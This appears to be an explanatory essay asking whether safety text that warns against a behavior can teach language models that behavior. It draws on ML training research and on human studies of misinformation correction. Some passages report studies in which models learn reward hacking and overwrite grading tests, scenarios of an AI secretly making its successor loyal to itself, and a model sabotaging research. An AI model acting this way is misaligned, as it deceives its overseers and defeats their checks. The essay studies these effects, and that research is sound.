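# Whether Warning-Framed Safety Data Can Teach the Behaviors It Warns Against

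## How a model could learn from a warning

The Python documentation for sqlite3, a module for reading and writing SQLite databases, explains how to put a value, such as a name that a user has typed, into a database query. It first shows the wrong way, with several lines of working code that paste the typed text straight into the query, labeled with the comment "Never do this -- insecure!" An attacker who types a closing quotation mark and the words OR TRUE can make that code return every row in the table, an attack known as SQL injection. The documentation then gives the safe method, in which the query contains a placeholder and the program supplies the value separately.

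Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that developers collect from the web, including public documentation. A model trained on the sqlite3 page could learn that the code it warns against is dangerous, but it could also become more likely to write that code. The same uncertainty applies to much writing on AI safety, which condemns deceiving users or cheating on tests by describing AI systems that do so. Warning-framed data is text that presents a behavior or a claim while saying that it is bad, false or unfit to copy.

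Python users have argued about whether a warning is enough to keep people from copying insecure code. Mor (2016), in *sqlite documentation bug*, asked the maintainers to print only secure code, because someone glancing at the example could copy the insecure lines without reading the comment. R. David Murray replied that the words "Never do this" were pretty hard to miss. Berker Peksag drafted a patch that moved the insecure lines into their own block, but Peksag (2018) closed the request without applying the patch. Jia, Gerlach and Aasland (2022), in *Improve sqlite3 injection attack example*, lengthened the insecure example with a worked attack. All of this is reasonable for a person who sees and understands the comment, but whether the warning works for a language model depends on what training does with the comment.

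### Next-token prediction and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, explains how training uses these probabilities. At each position in a document, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61, so a lower probability gives a higher loss. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average loss.

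To write text, the model samples a token from its own predictions, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Because the model uses the same probabilities to predict documents and to write them, training on a document about insecure code can affect how it writes code.

Developers apply this procedure in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, most of it from the web. Midtraining comes between pretraining and the final stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as an intermediate phase, usually on more specialized text such as code, mathematics and instructions, mixed with some general text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards.

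Most of a model's training happens before post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining used 100 billion, and a further stage taught the models to handle long documents. Post-training consisted of finetuning on example responses, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program strengthens those that score well. For the largest model, post-training took about nine of the 56 days of training.

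A warning can enter at any of these stages, and how training handles it depends on the stage. In pretraining, the sqlite3 page is ordinary text, and the model is trained to predict its insecure lines like any others. The words "never do this" are also just tokens to predict, and they don't mark those lines as rejected in the training calculation. When a model is trained on pairs of responses, by contrast, the developer marks one response as rejected, and the training favors the other.

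### What the loss does with a warning

Call the warning W and the content that follows it C. In the sqlite3 case, W is the comment and C is the insecure code. The probability of the two together is the probability of the warning times the probability of the code given the warning, P(W) × P(C|W). Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

loss = −log P(W) − log P(C|W)

Training makes both terms smaller, so the warning becomes more likely in this kind of passage and the insecure code becomes more likely after the warning. The formula does not include the probability of insecure code when no warning precedes it, which is what matters to a user who asks a chatbot for a database query.

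Two imaginary models, with invented numbers, show how much this leaves open. Both start with a 1% chance of writing a warning in a passage about queries, and a 10% chance of writing insecure code whether or not a warning comes first. Both then train on warned examples.

| | Before training | Model that keeps the cases apart | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing the warning | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
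| Chance of insecure code after a warning | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loss on the warned document | 6.91 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Chance of insecure code with no warning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance of insecure code overall | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The two trained models fit the document equally well, so their loss on it doesn't show which one has learned something about warnings and which has learned a bad habit. As the bottom row shows, even the model that keeps the cases apart now produces insecure code more often, because it sometimes writes the warning itself and then continues with what usually follows. The insecure-code experiment in *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) suggests this can happen, since every output from its warning-trained models also included the warning text.

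The figure of 0.50 comes from imagining a very simple model that computes its tendency to write insecure code by adding a general inclination to an extra amount that applies only after a warning. Both are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of insecure code divided by the chance of secure code. When the model trains on a warned example, raising either number lowers the loss by the same amount, so gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, raises both equally. Going from 10% to 90% after a warning takes a rise of about 4.4 in log-odds. Half of that rise goes into the general inclination, which takes the unwarned chance from 10% to 50%. Real models have billions of weights and may not split the change in half, but they use many of the same weights in warned and unwarned passages, so it is natural to expect some spillover.

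In the same toy model, two things could limit the spillover. One is the rest of the training data. Examples of secure code without a warning lower the general inclination again and don't change the extra amount. Such examples are common in a large, varied corpus but absent from a short round of finetuning on warned examples alone. The other is how well the model already predicts what follows a warning. Suppose it starts with an 80% chance of insecure code after a warning, because it has already learned what people print under the words "never do this". Then training on the example changes little. Reaching 90% takes a rise of only 0.8 in log-odds, and the unwarned chance goes from 10% to about 14%. A warning could therefore reduce the spillover in a model that has learned what usually follows one, because the bad code would be unsurprising. Experiments are needed to tell whether real models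 behave this way.

Some evidence suggests that models can keep labeled cases apart. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested a method that puts a document's source in front of its text during pretraining. When the researchers later prompted the model with the address of the English Wikipedia, it produced less toxic text, and the reduction was larger than in a model trained without source labels. But a web address is a far simpler label than a warning, and the study tested whether adding the label helps, whereas the worry about warning-framed data is what happens when the label is missing.

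*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) directly measures leakage, which occurs when a trained trait appears without its training-time label. On a set of Python problems with one family of models, leakage ranged from 0.044 to 0.137 across four label words, while repeating the training with different random seeds changed it by only 0.014. The choice of label word therefore made a real difference, even with the formula unchanged.

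The order of the warning and the code also matters, because this kind of model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. If the insecure code comes first and the warning second, the loss becomes −log P(C) − log P(W|C), and training directly raises the probability of the code when no warning precedes it. The same problem arises when a retraction appears at the end of an article, but not on the Python page, where the comment is at the top.

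Developers can also change the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) explains that conventional finetuning on instructions and responses sets the loss on the prompt to zero. A warning in the prompt then still influences the prediction of the response, but the model isn't trained to write warnings, and only −log P(C|W) remains. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) changes this remaining term by marking risky tokens and altering the loss on them. One version penalizes the model for giving those tokens high probability. The method is meant to let the model learn from toxic text without being trained to produce it.

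### Documents that only describe the behavior

The documents discussed so far include the bad code in full, but much safety writing contains no example a model could copy. An article might report that AI systems exploit flaws in their tests without showing a case of it. Such an article can affect a model's behavior only if the model turns the description into action.

A model can use facts from its training that the prompt does not mention, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual example. After training on documents stating that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, a model answers in German when a prompt addresses it as Pangolin without mentioning any language.

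Berglund and colleagues introduced the idea in *Taken out of context* (2023). Their models failed the test with a standard finetuning setup but succeeded once the training data included paraphrases of the chatbot descriptions, and with that change larger models did better. When the facts came from two sources, the models learned to favor the more reliable one, which gives some reason to hope that a model will take account of a warning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested the reverse inference and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could use facts it had learned earlier to work out which fictional chatbot had produced a set of replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing so. A null result in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one.

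According to *Tell, don't show* (2023), a model can do this reasoning while it is answering, by drawing on a remembered fact, or training can derive new facts from old ones and store them in the weights. Both processes are hard to monitor because they need not appear in the model's written output.

Out-of-context reasoning can make a warning more effective or undermine it. A model that has learned "this code lets attackers in" may avoid that code when someone asks for a secure website. But if a model learns "AI systems cheat when they can" from an article that condemns the cheating, it may apply that claim to itself.

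To study such effects, researchers have a language model write the documents. The method is called synthetic document finetuning, and *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes it in detail. The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a chosen claim is true. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for particular documents. It then drafts each document in full, criticizes the draft and revises it. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train an existing model to predict them all. They begin each synthetic document with a short tag, which they exclude from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model brings up the new claim when answering unrelated questions.

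Training on documents can teach a model facts better than training on chats with the same content. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why* when they converted documents about the values of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into chats and compared the two. They guess that models are used to picking up true information from documents, whereas chats might only teach that the assistant makes things up when someone asks about the topic.

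The method sacrifices some realism. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on between 92 and 150 million tokens about a single subject, placed together at the end of pretraining, and they name this volume as a key limitation. (Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure while defeating the task's purpose.) In an ordinary corpus, the same facts would be scattered among trillions of tokens about other subjects. Experiments of this kind show that an effect can happen, but they provide much less information about how large it would be in a commercial model.

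### Four things a warning might teach

"The model learned it" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that measures one of them may say little about the others.

The mildest thing a model could learn from a warning is knowledge of the behavior. After training on the sqlite3 page, a model may be able to explain SQL injection and recognize it in someone else's program. Researchers measure this knowledge with recall questions or recognition tests. It is usually what the writer of a warning wants to teach, and removing the bad examples can weaken it. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on text filtered for toxicity are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity.

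Believing a claim takes more than repeating it, since a model can repeat a claim without relying on it. Slocum and colleagues test for belief in three ways. First, they check whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Second, they check whether the model keeps to the claim when challenged, for instance when a second model argues against it for four turns. Third, they use linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to check whether it represents the claim as it represents true statements. These tests can give conflicting results. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

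A model may form expectations about how AI systems act and take itself to be one of those systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measure such expectations with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one acceptable action and one harmful action that would serve many possible goals. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own. The model reads that it is an AI assistant and picks an option. The researchers treat these choices as a measure of how the model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave, and they call the underlying distribution of behaviors the alignment prior.

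The fourth outcome, a tendency to act, is the one that does damage. To test for it with the sqlite3 page, a researcher could ask the model for database code without mentioning security and count how often the result is open to attack. The count means little unless it is compared with the counts for the model before training and for a model trained on the same code without the warnings. To test for cheating, Hu and colleagues gave models programming problems and the code that would grade their answers, which contained a flaw that let an answer replace the test. They then ran the models' programs to see whether any had done so. In their broader tasks, another model judged whether a response was, for example, pretentious, and they concede that a well-behaved model could meet some of those criteria.

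A model fresh from pretraining acts by predicting, so there is little difference between what it expects an AI to do and what it does itself. Post-training can make the two differ. Kutasov and colleagues placed a version of Claude in a story that tempts an AI to sabotage research, and it misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model then falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs in general. A test that uses only the assistant's own name could miss an expectation that the model learned from a warning.

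### Why compare models with people

Psychologists have long studied a similar setup in people. A participant reads a claim, reads a correction saying it is false, and later answers questions without seeing the correction. In the notation above, the experimenter presents C with W and then looks for C without W. Research on correcting misinformation also distinguishes remembering a correction from acting on it, much like the distinction between knowledge and conduct in a model.

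Three effects from that research come up repeatedly. The continued influence effect is the tendency to keep using information after accepting that it was corrected. The familiarity backfire effect is the proposed tendency of a correction to strengthen a false belief by repeating it. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. Psychologists have also compared kinds of correction, including refutation, which explains why a claim is wrong and, where possible, what is true instead.

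Comparing models with human readers can suggest which warnings to test, but it is not enough to determine the results. A person who reads "this is false" can decide to disregard what follows. Next-token training adjusts a model's weights to make the words after the label more likely, whatever the label means, so any protection has to come from how the model connects the label to those words.

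## The warehouse fire: corrected information that people keep using

Much of the evidence for the continued influence effect comes from experiments using a made-up story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. The psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced the story in 1988, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan adapted it for experiments published from 1992 to 1994. The researchers count how often participants refer to a withdrawn claim about what fed the fire when they answer questions about the story.

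### The closet that was empty

*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) prints the full story, which consists of 13 short messages from the investigation. A fire captain suggests that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet started the fire. A police investigator named Lucas then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later messages mention thick, oily smoke, several explosions, and two firefighters who went to the hospital after breathing toxic fumes. Burning paint and bursting cylinders would explain all of this. But in a second message, Lucas says that the closet was empty before the fire.

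Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave versions of this story to 64 undergraduates and told them not to turn back to earlier pages. One group read the retraction directly after the claim about the paint, and another read it near the end of the story. A control group never read about paint or cylinders and instead read in the fifth message that the closet was empty.

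The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions covered facts from the messages. Ten more required an inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" or "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" The last two covered whether the students had noticed any correction or contradiction. The person who scored the answers didn't know which group each student was in.

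Students who read the late retraction referred to the paint or cylinders as if they had really been there 2.7 times on average, compared with 3.5 times for the immediate retraction group and 1.0 for the control group. The difference between the two retraction groups was not statistically significant, but both differed clearly from the control group. Forgetting doesn't explain the result, because everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction, and the pattern on the inference questions stayed the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the students who hadn't recalled it.

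This experiment had no group that read the claim without a retraction, so it could not show how much the retraction helped. The first experiment in the 1993 paper did include such a group. Its 61 students averaged 3.88 inferences involving the paint and cylinders when nobody withdrew the claim, and 3.40 when Lucas did. That difference was not significant either, and the plain statement that the closet was empty had almost no effect on the answers to these questions.

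### What a replacement cause changed

In that paper's second experiment, Johnson and Seifert had 81 students read a longer version of the story. Two groups read that the closet had been empty. One of these groups then read a list of the warehouse's usual supplies, and the other read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and several suspicious, emptied steel drums in the storage hall. A third group read the claim about the paint without a retraction. The fourth read about the rags and drums but not the paint.

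| Average number per student | Claim, no retraction | Claim, then retraction | Claim, then retraction and signs of arson | Signs of arson only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences involving paint and cylinders | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Inferences involving arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct references to paint and cylinders | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

Once students had another cause, they largely stopped explaining the fire by the paint. They averaged 2.60 such inferences, close to the 2.10 from students who had never read about paint. The 2.10 is well above zero because the scoring also counted answers that blamed general carelessness. The students given another cause made about as many arson inferences as those who had read only about arson.

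The bottom row is less encouraging because students with a replacement cause still mentioned the paint and cylinders, without saying that the claim was false, almost as often as everyone else who had read about them. Some of these mentions may be harmless, since the count includes the free-recall test, where a student might be retelling the story. The replacement cause changed what the students inferred much more than what they mentioned, so counting only mentions would have missed its benefit.

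Later evidence for the benefit is mixed. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran the experiment online with the materials from Johnson and Seifert's 1994 paper. When 78 participants typed their own answers, a plain retraction and a retraction that offered signs of arson as a replacement cause both reduced references to the paint, but it was unclear which worked better. When another 75 participants divided points among ready-made explanations, only the retraction with a replacement cause produced a significant reduction compared with no retraction. The difference between the two retractions was not significant, although a separate Bayesian analysis favored a difference by about four to one. These results are compatible with a useful benefit, but the groups of 20 to 33 people were too small to estimate its size precisely.

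The fire story also seems unusually likely to show continued influence. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* compares it with a story about a van crash. After a plain correction, 65% of participants who read about the fire acknowledged the correction but still used the false claim at least once, compared with 22% for the van crash. Most participants who read about the crash remembered the correction and never used the false claim. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on impressions of a person rather than explanations of an accident. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, including one that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, which a later message sometimes retracted. The evidence that the retracted statement still affected their impression of John was mixed.

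### Incomplete correction and backfire

When people keep using a claim after a correction, the correction has usually worked in part rather than backfired. Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 20 on a 100-point scale if they have never heard it, and at 60 after reading it as true. A correction that brings the rating back to 20 has worked completely, and one that brings it to 35 has removed most of the effect. A correction backfires if people end up believing the claim more than they did before the correction, which in this example means a rating above 60.

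But someone who had never heard the claim starts at 20. If reading the claim and its correction together moves that person to 35, the correction has slightly spread the belief, even though it would have helped someone who already held it.

The fire experiments show that correction was incomplete, because people who read the claim and its retraction still relied on the claim more than people who never read it. In the table, people given the retraction alone made slightly fewer inferences about the paint and slightly more direct references to it than people given no retraction, but neither difference amounts to a backfire.

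Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. The average remaining influence was a correlation of −.05, which only just reached statistical significance (p = .045). Between two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, far smaller than the gaps in the fire experiments. But the average covers quite different situations. Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when time passed before the correction arrived, and they worked better when the person who made the claim also withdrew it.

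Researchers dispute whether a later meta-analysis shows that corrections fail or partly succeed. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding errors, their estimate was d = 0.11, or 0.11 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this figure pools two distinct effects. Chan and Albarracin had counted the drop in belief after a correction as positive and the false belief that remained as negative.

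In the example above, a correction that lowers the rating from 60 to 40 removes 20 points and leaves 20 points, and the average of +20 and −20 is zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds, loses five, and concludes that the diet had no effect because the five pounds lost and the five not lost average to zero. When he analyzed the two outcomes separately, corrections reduced belief by d = 0.48, and the remaining belief was d = 0.39.

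Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the pooling partly on practical grounds. Only 28% of the experiments measured both outcomes, so combining the two let them use more of the data, and they were mainly interested in what makes corrections more or less successful. They also say they never claimed corrections had no effect, and report a reduction in belief of d = 0.39. But they mistakenly treat a negative pooled value as a sign of backfire. A correction that lowers the rating from 60 to 50 removes 10 points and leaves 30, so the pooled value is negative even though people believe the claim less than before.

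Simmons advises against citing even the separate averages, because the underlying studies differ so much. Both averages may also be too high. Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish ineffective ones, and that researchers who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little belief persisted. The finding that corrections usually reduce belief but often don't eliminate it is much more secure than either average.

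### Why people keep using a retracted claim

Johnson and Seifert favor the explanation that the correction leaves a gap in the reader's account of events. The paint and cylinders explain the smoke, the explosions and the fumes. If the closet was empty, nothing in the story explains them, so a reader who has to answer a question about the explosions goes back to the only cause the story gave. If the story also mentions signs of arson, the reader has another cause and no longer needs the paint.

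Their 1993 paper tested this against the simpler idea that people use whatever is easy to remember. One group read that the warehouse closet was empty and that a store across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. In this group, 80% remembered what the store sold, but they made only 1.13 inferences involving those materials on average, compared with 3.40 in the group that read the claim and its retraction. Remembering the materials was evidently not enough to make people use them in their inferences. But paint across the street is irrelevant to the fire on almost any theory, so the result does little to explain why people use paint that might have been in the closet.

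Another explanation is that readers store the retraction but don't revise the conclusions they had drawn from the original claim. Johnson and Seifert tested one version of this idea by comparing early and late retractions. Students who read the retraction immediately had little chance to draw conclusions from the paint beforehand, yet they used the paint in their explanations as often as students who read the retraction later. Leftover conclusions therefore can't fully explain the effect, although with a group of about 20 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

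A newer version of the integration account assumes that nothing in memory gets erased. According to *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation*, which summarizes the theory, old information becomes active automatically, whether or not it is correct. The correction must be active at the same time for the two to become linked, and afterwards they compete. This would explain why repeating the false claim while correcting it can help.

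In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading 12 short news stories, half of which replaced an earlier cause with a new one. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the original cause averaged 0.70 without a retraction and 0.55 with one. It fell to 0.49 when the retraction also reminded readers of the original claim, and more of those readers mentioned that the explanation had changed. No group read the stories without the original cause, so the experiment can't show how much of the 0.49 is continued influence and how much is what readers would have guessed without it.

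The same study also tested a prediction of the integration account. If linking a correction to a claim takes working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over short periods, then people with more of it should handle corrections better. Wong and colleagues found no such relationship in the questionnaire answers, and earlier studies have had mixed results. But the memory tests were unreliable (two halves of the same test correlated at only about .3), so the study could have missed a real relationship. Better readers did reduce their reliance on the original cause more after a retraction.

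Both the gap account and the integration account treat continued use of the claim as an error. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, argue that it can result from a rational process, because the first report may still be some evidence after a second one contradicts it. For example, a reader might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that paint was in the closet, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the first report is eight times as likely when the paint was there as when it was not, it raises the odds to 8 to 9, or 47%. If the retraction is four times as likely when the closet was empty, it lowers the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. The reader has reasoned correctly and still believes the claim more than at the start. The belief returns to 10% only if the retraction is as strong as the first report, or if it shows that the first report was worthless.

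How much weight a retraction deserves depends on who makes it. *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* argues that earlier work overlooked how reliable the sources of the claim and the retraction are, and whether one depends on the other. It finds that ordinary people accept assumptions under which continued influence is rational. In the fire story, Lucas relays both messages, and a reader might reasonably take the second to replace the first, in which case less of the continued influence would be rational. Accepting the assumptions is also different from doing the calculation, and *The rational continued influence of misinformation* reports that very few participants managed the complex update that the model requires.

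The rational account can explain the benefit of a replacement cause as well as the gap account can. Explosions are evidence of gas cylinders if nothing else explains them, and learning about drums of fuel makes the cylinders less likely. Johnson and Seifert's best-known result therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, but telling people why the first report was wrong should do so better. If someone learns that the report was a mistake, it is no longer evidence, but the explosions still lack a cause. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation*, 65% of participants who read a plain correction used the claim about the fire while acknowledging the correction. The figure was 81% among those told that the claim was an error and 50% among those told that it was a lie. The 81% figure is hard to reconcile with careful weighing of evidence.

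A study of a political accusation fits the rational account better. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) asked 200 Americans how likely it was that a fictional politician had taken a bribe. Their ratings rose by about eight points out of 100 when a prosecutor accused him and returned to within three points of the starting level when a second prosecutor denied it. The changes were roughly what a Bayesian calculation from each person's own assumptions predicted, though smaller. But the accusation had persuaded people only slightly, so there was little belief to persist. The researchers also asked directly whether the claim was true, whereas the fire experiments let people use the claim without thinking about its truth.

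That difference matters for the remaining explanation, which is that people fail to retrieve the retraction at the right moment. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes how a false claim can come to mind automatically while the memory that it is false does not. High recall of the correction doesn't rule this out, because students who recall it when asked about it may still not think of it when a question about explosions reminds them of gas cylinders. *To be continued*, a preprint revised in January 2026, discusses newer theories in which people do retrieve the retraction but rely on the claim anyway, because of their motives or the way they reason.

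The most direct evidence for retrieval failure comes from two larger experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers, with 157 and 166 participants. In each, one group learned of the claim only from its correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. These people had no chance to build an explanation of the fire around the paint, so on the gap account they should have had no trouble leaving it out. Yet they referred to the paint about as often as people who had first read the claim as true and then seen it corrected.

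The result of the experiment with typed answers is hard to interpret because even the group that read no correction gave a similar number of references. The result is clearer in the experiment with ready-made explanations, where both groups that read a correction chose the paint significantly less often than the group that read the claim uncorrected. Neither experiment included people who had never heard of the paint, so we don't know how much influence the correction itself added. A model trained on warning-framed data is in much the same position as the people who read only the correction, because the text that rejects a claim or behavior may also be the first to introduce it.

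## The vaccine flyer: whether repeating a myth strengthens it

A correction usually has to state the claim it rejects. In the mid-2000s, two studies suggested that repeating the claim could do more harm than the correction did good. One tested older adults' memory for health claims, and the other tested a government flyer about the flu vaccine. They became the main evidence for this "familiarity backfire effect". Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect, although they support part of the proposed explanation for it.

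### Three warnings and three days

Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, showed health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel" to 32 people aged 71 to 86 and 32 people aged 18 to 25. Each claim appeared for five seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false" for a second and a half. Half of the claims appeared once and half three times, always with their label. All the claims were actually true, because the researchers didn't want to teach anyone false medical information. They rotated the labels so that each claim was equally likely to be labeled true or false.

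Some participants took a test after half an hour and others after three days. The test mixed in new claims, and participants had to call each claim true, false or new.

| Share of "false" claims called true | One warning | Three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, after half an hour | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, after three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, after three days | 24% | 14% |

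Repeating the warning helped everyone except the older adults tested after three days, who accepted more of the claims when they had read three warnings than when they had read one. That result comes from only 32 older adults split between two delays. The experiment also can't show backfire, because every claim came with a label, and showing backfire would require comparing three warnings with no warning or with never seeing the claim. Older adults called about 14% of the new claims true after three days, but that isn't a fair baseline, because participants could give a separate answer for claims they recognized as new.

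In a second experiment, some claims appeared twice with question marks and received their label only on the third showing. Twenty minutes later, older adults called 35% of the false ones true, compared with 24% of false claims they had seen once. Younger adults also remembered late labels less well, but they didn't lean toward calling claims true.

### What the flyer study found

A flyer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) listed myths about flu vaccination, such as "The side effects are worse than the flu," and answered each with facts. *Metacognitive experiences and the intricacies of setting people straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which some people read this flyer, some read a version with only the facts, and some read neither.

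People who read the full flyer called 4% of the myths true right afterward and 15% true thirty minutes later. They called 3% of the facts false at first and 2% false after the delay. Both flyers initially increased people's intention to get vaccinated. After thirty minutes, the facts-only flyer still did, but people who had read the full flyer reported lower intentions than people who had read neither flyer.

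Only the result about intentions is evidence of backfire. The rise from 4% to 15% shows that readers forgot some of what they had learned, but they still correctly identified about 85% of the myths as false. The chapter also doesn't report how many myths people would have accepted without reading the flyer. Later accounts sometimes exaggerate this result. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, for example, reports that most people had difficulty telling the myths from the facts after thirty minutes.

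The researchers never published the study in full, and the chapter omits the intention scores and the number of participants. A registry entry on the site Decentrialz lists 175 people, which would leave roughly 30 to 35 in each group. According to the longer summary in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the entry, readers of the full flyer had lower intentions after thirty minutes than readers of the facts-only version. But the claim of backfire depends on comparing readers of the full flyer with people who read no flyer. The chapter reports that comparison and the summary doesn't, but without the data nobody can check how strong the result was.

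### When familiarity outlasts the label

The proposed explanation starts from a difference between two kinds of memory. Recognizing a statement is quick and automatic, while remembering where it came from, or whether someone called it false, takes more effort. Memory for these details fades faster, especially in older people, and distraction weakens it more. A few days after a warning about shark cartilage, a person may recognize the claim that it helps arthritis but not remember the warning. Since most of what people hear is true, they may take the claim's familiarity as a sign that it is true.

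A large body of research on the illusory truth effect supports the last step. Schwarz and colleagues trace the idea that repetition makes a statement seem truer to a 1945 study of wartime rumors, in which repetition was the best predictor of belief. They attribute the effect to familiar statements being easier to process, and cite experiments that made statements easier to process without repeating them. People were more likely to accept "Osorno is a city in Chile" when its color was easy to read against the background, and they judged "woes unite foes" truer than "woes unite enemies."

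People seem to infer truth from familiarity rather than accept familiar claims automatically. Skurnik and colleagues cite another experiment in which familiarity made claims seem less true when people thought that the claims they had seen before were probably false. They also argue against the theory that people first accept everything they read and then attach a mental "false" tag to what they reject. On that theory, three warnings should make the tag more likely to stay attached than one warning would, whatever the delay, but after three days older adults did worse with three warnings than with one.

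The illusory truth effect alone doesn't imply that corrections backfire. A correction makes a claim more familiar, which raises belief, but also labels it false, which lowers belief. It backfires only if the increase is larger than the decrease. As people forget the label, their belief will probably drift back up, but it could stop at or below the level of people who never heard the claim.

Persuasion research describes a similar pattern, called the sleeper effect. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported that articles from untrustworthy sources became more persuasive over four weeks, apparently because readers remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. The flyer readers' growing acceptance of myths fits this pattern. But the sleeper effect has been hard to reproduce. In 1974, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reported that they had failed to find it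 in seven attempts. In 1988, Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues reported that they could produce it reliably, but under narrow conditions. One was that people learned why they should distrust a message after reading it, a condition that a document opening with its warning would not meet.

A language model could show a similar pattern without forgetting anything, because training on text with warnings can also affect how it handles text without them. The human experiments are useful because they measure the combined effect of a claim and its label. They show that a claim can become more familiar without becoming more believed overall.

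### Attempts to find the effect again

*Patient knowledge and recall of health information* (Cameron, Roloff and colleagues, 2013) tested four flyers on 125 patients aged 50 and over at a Chicago clinic. Each patient received one flyer, chosen at random, by express mail. One flyer contained only facts, one contained facts and myths, one also refuted the myths, and one was an adapted later version of the CDC flyer. The patients answered 15 questions about flu before the mailing and again at a doctor's appointment about a week later.

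Among the 105 patients who finished, the average number of correct answers rose by 0.7 with the facts-only flyer, by about 1.5 with each of the two new flyers that included myths, and by 2.5 with the CDC flyer. Only the difference between the CDC flyer and the facts-only flyer was statistically significant. Patients who read only facts were also worst at remembering what their flyer said, although the test asked about myths that only their flyer left out. The study had no group without a flyer, and it was too small for the researchers to report vaccination intentions, so it didn't retest the original study's most worrying result.

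In *The role of familiarity in correcting inaccurate information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) set up conditions that should have favored backfire. They tested older as well as younger adults, presented each false claim three times, and waited up to three weeks before the final test. Belief after a correction was always lower than before it, even among older adults and after the longest delay. But the corrections wore off. Participants over 65 were worse at maintaining their disbelief, and over one week, hearing that a claim was true changed beliefs more lastingly than hearing that a claim was false. Familiarity would explain this difference, because it reinforces a "true" label and works against a "false" one.

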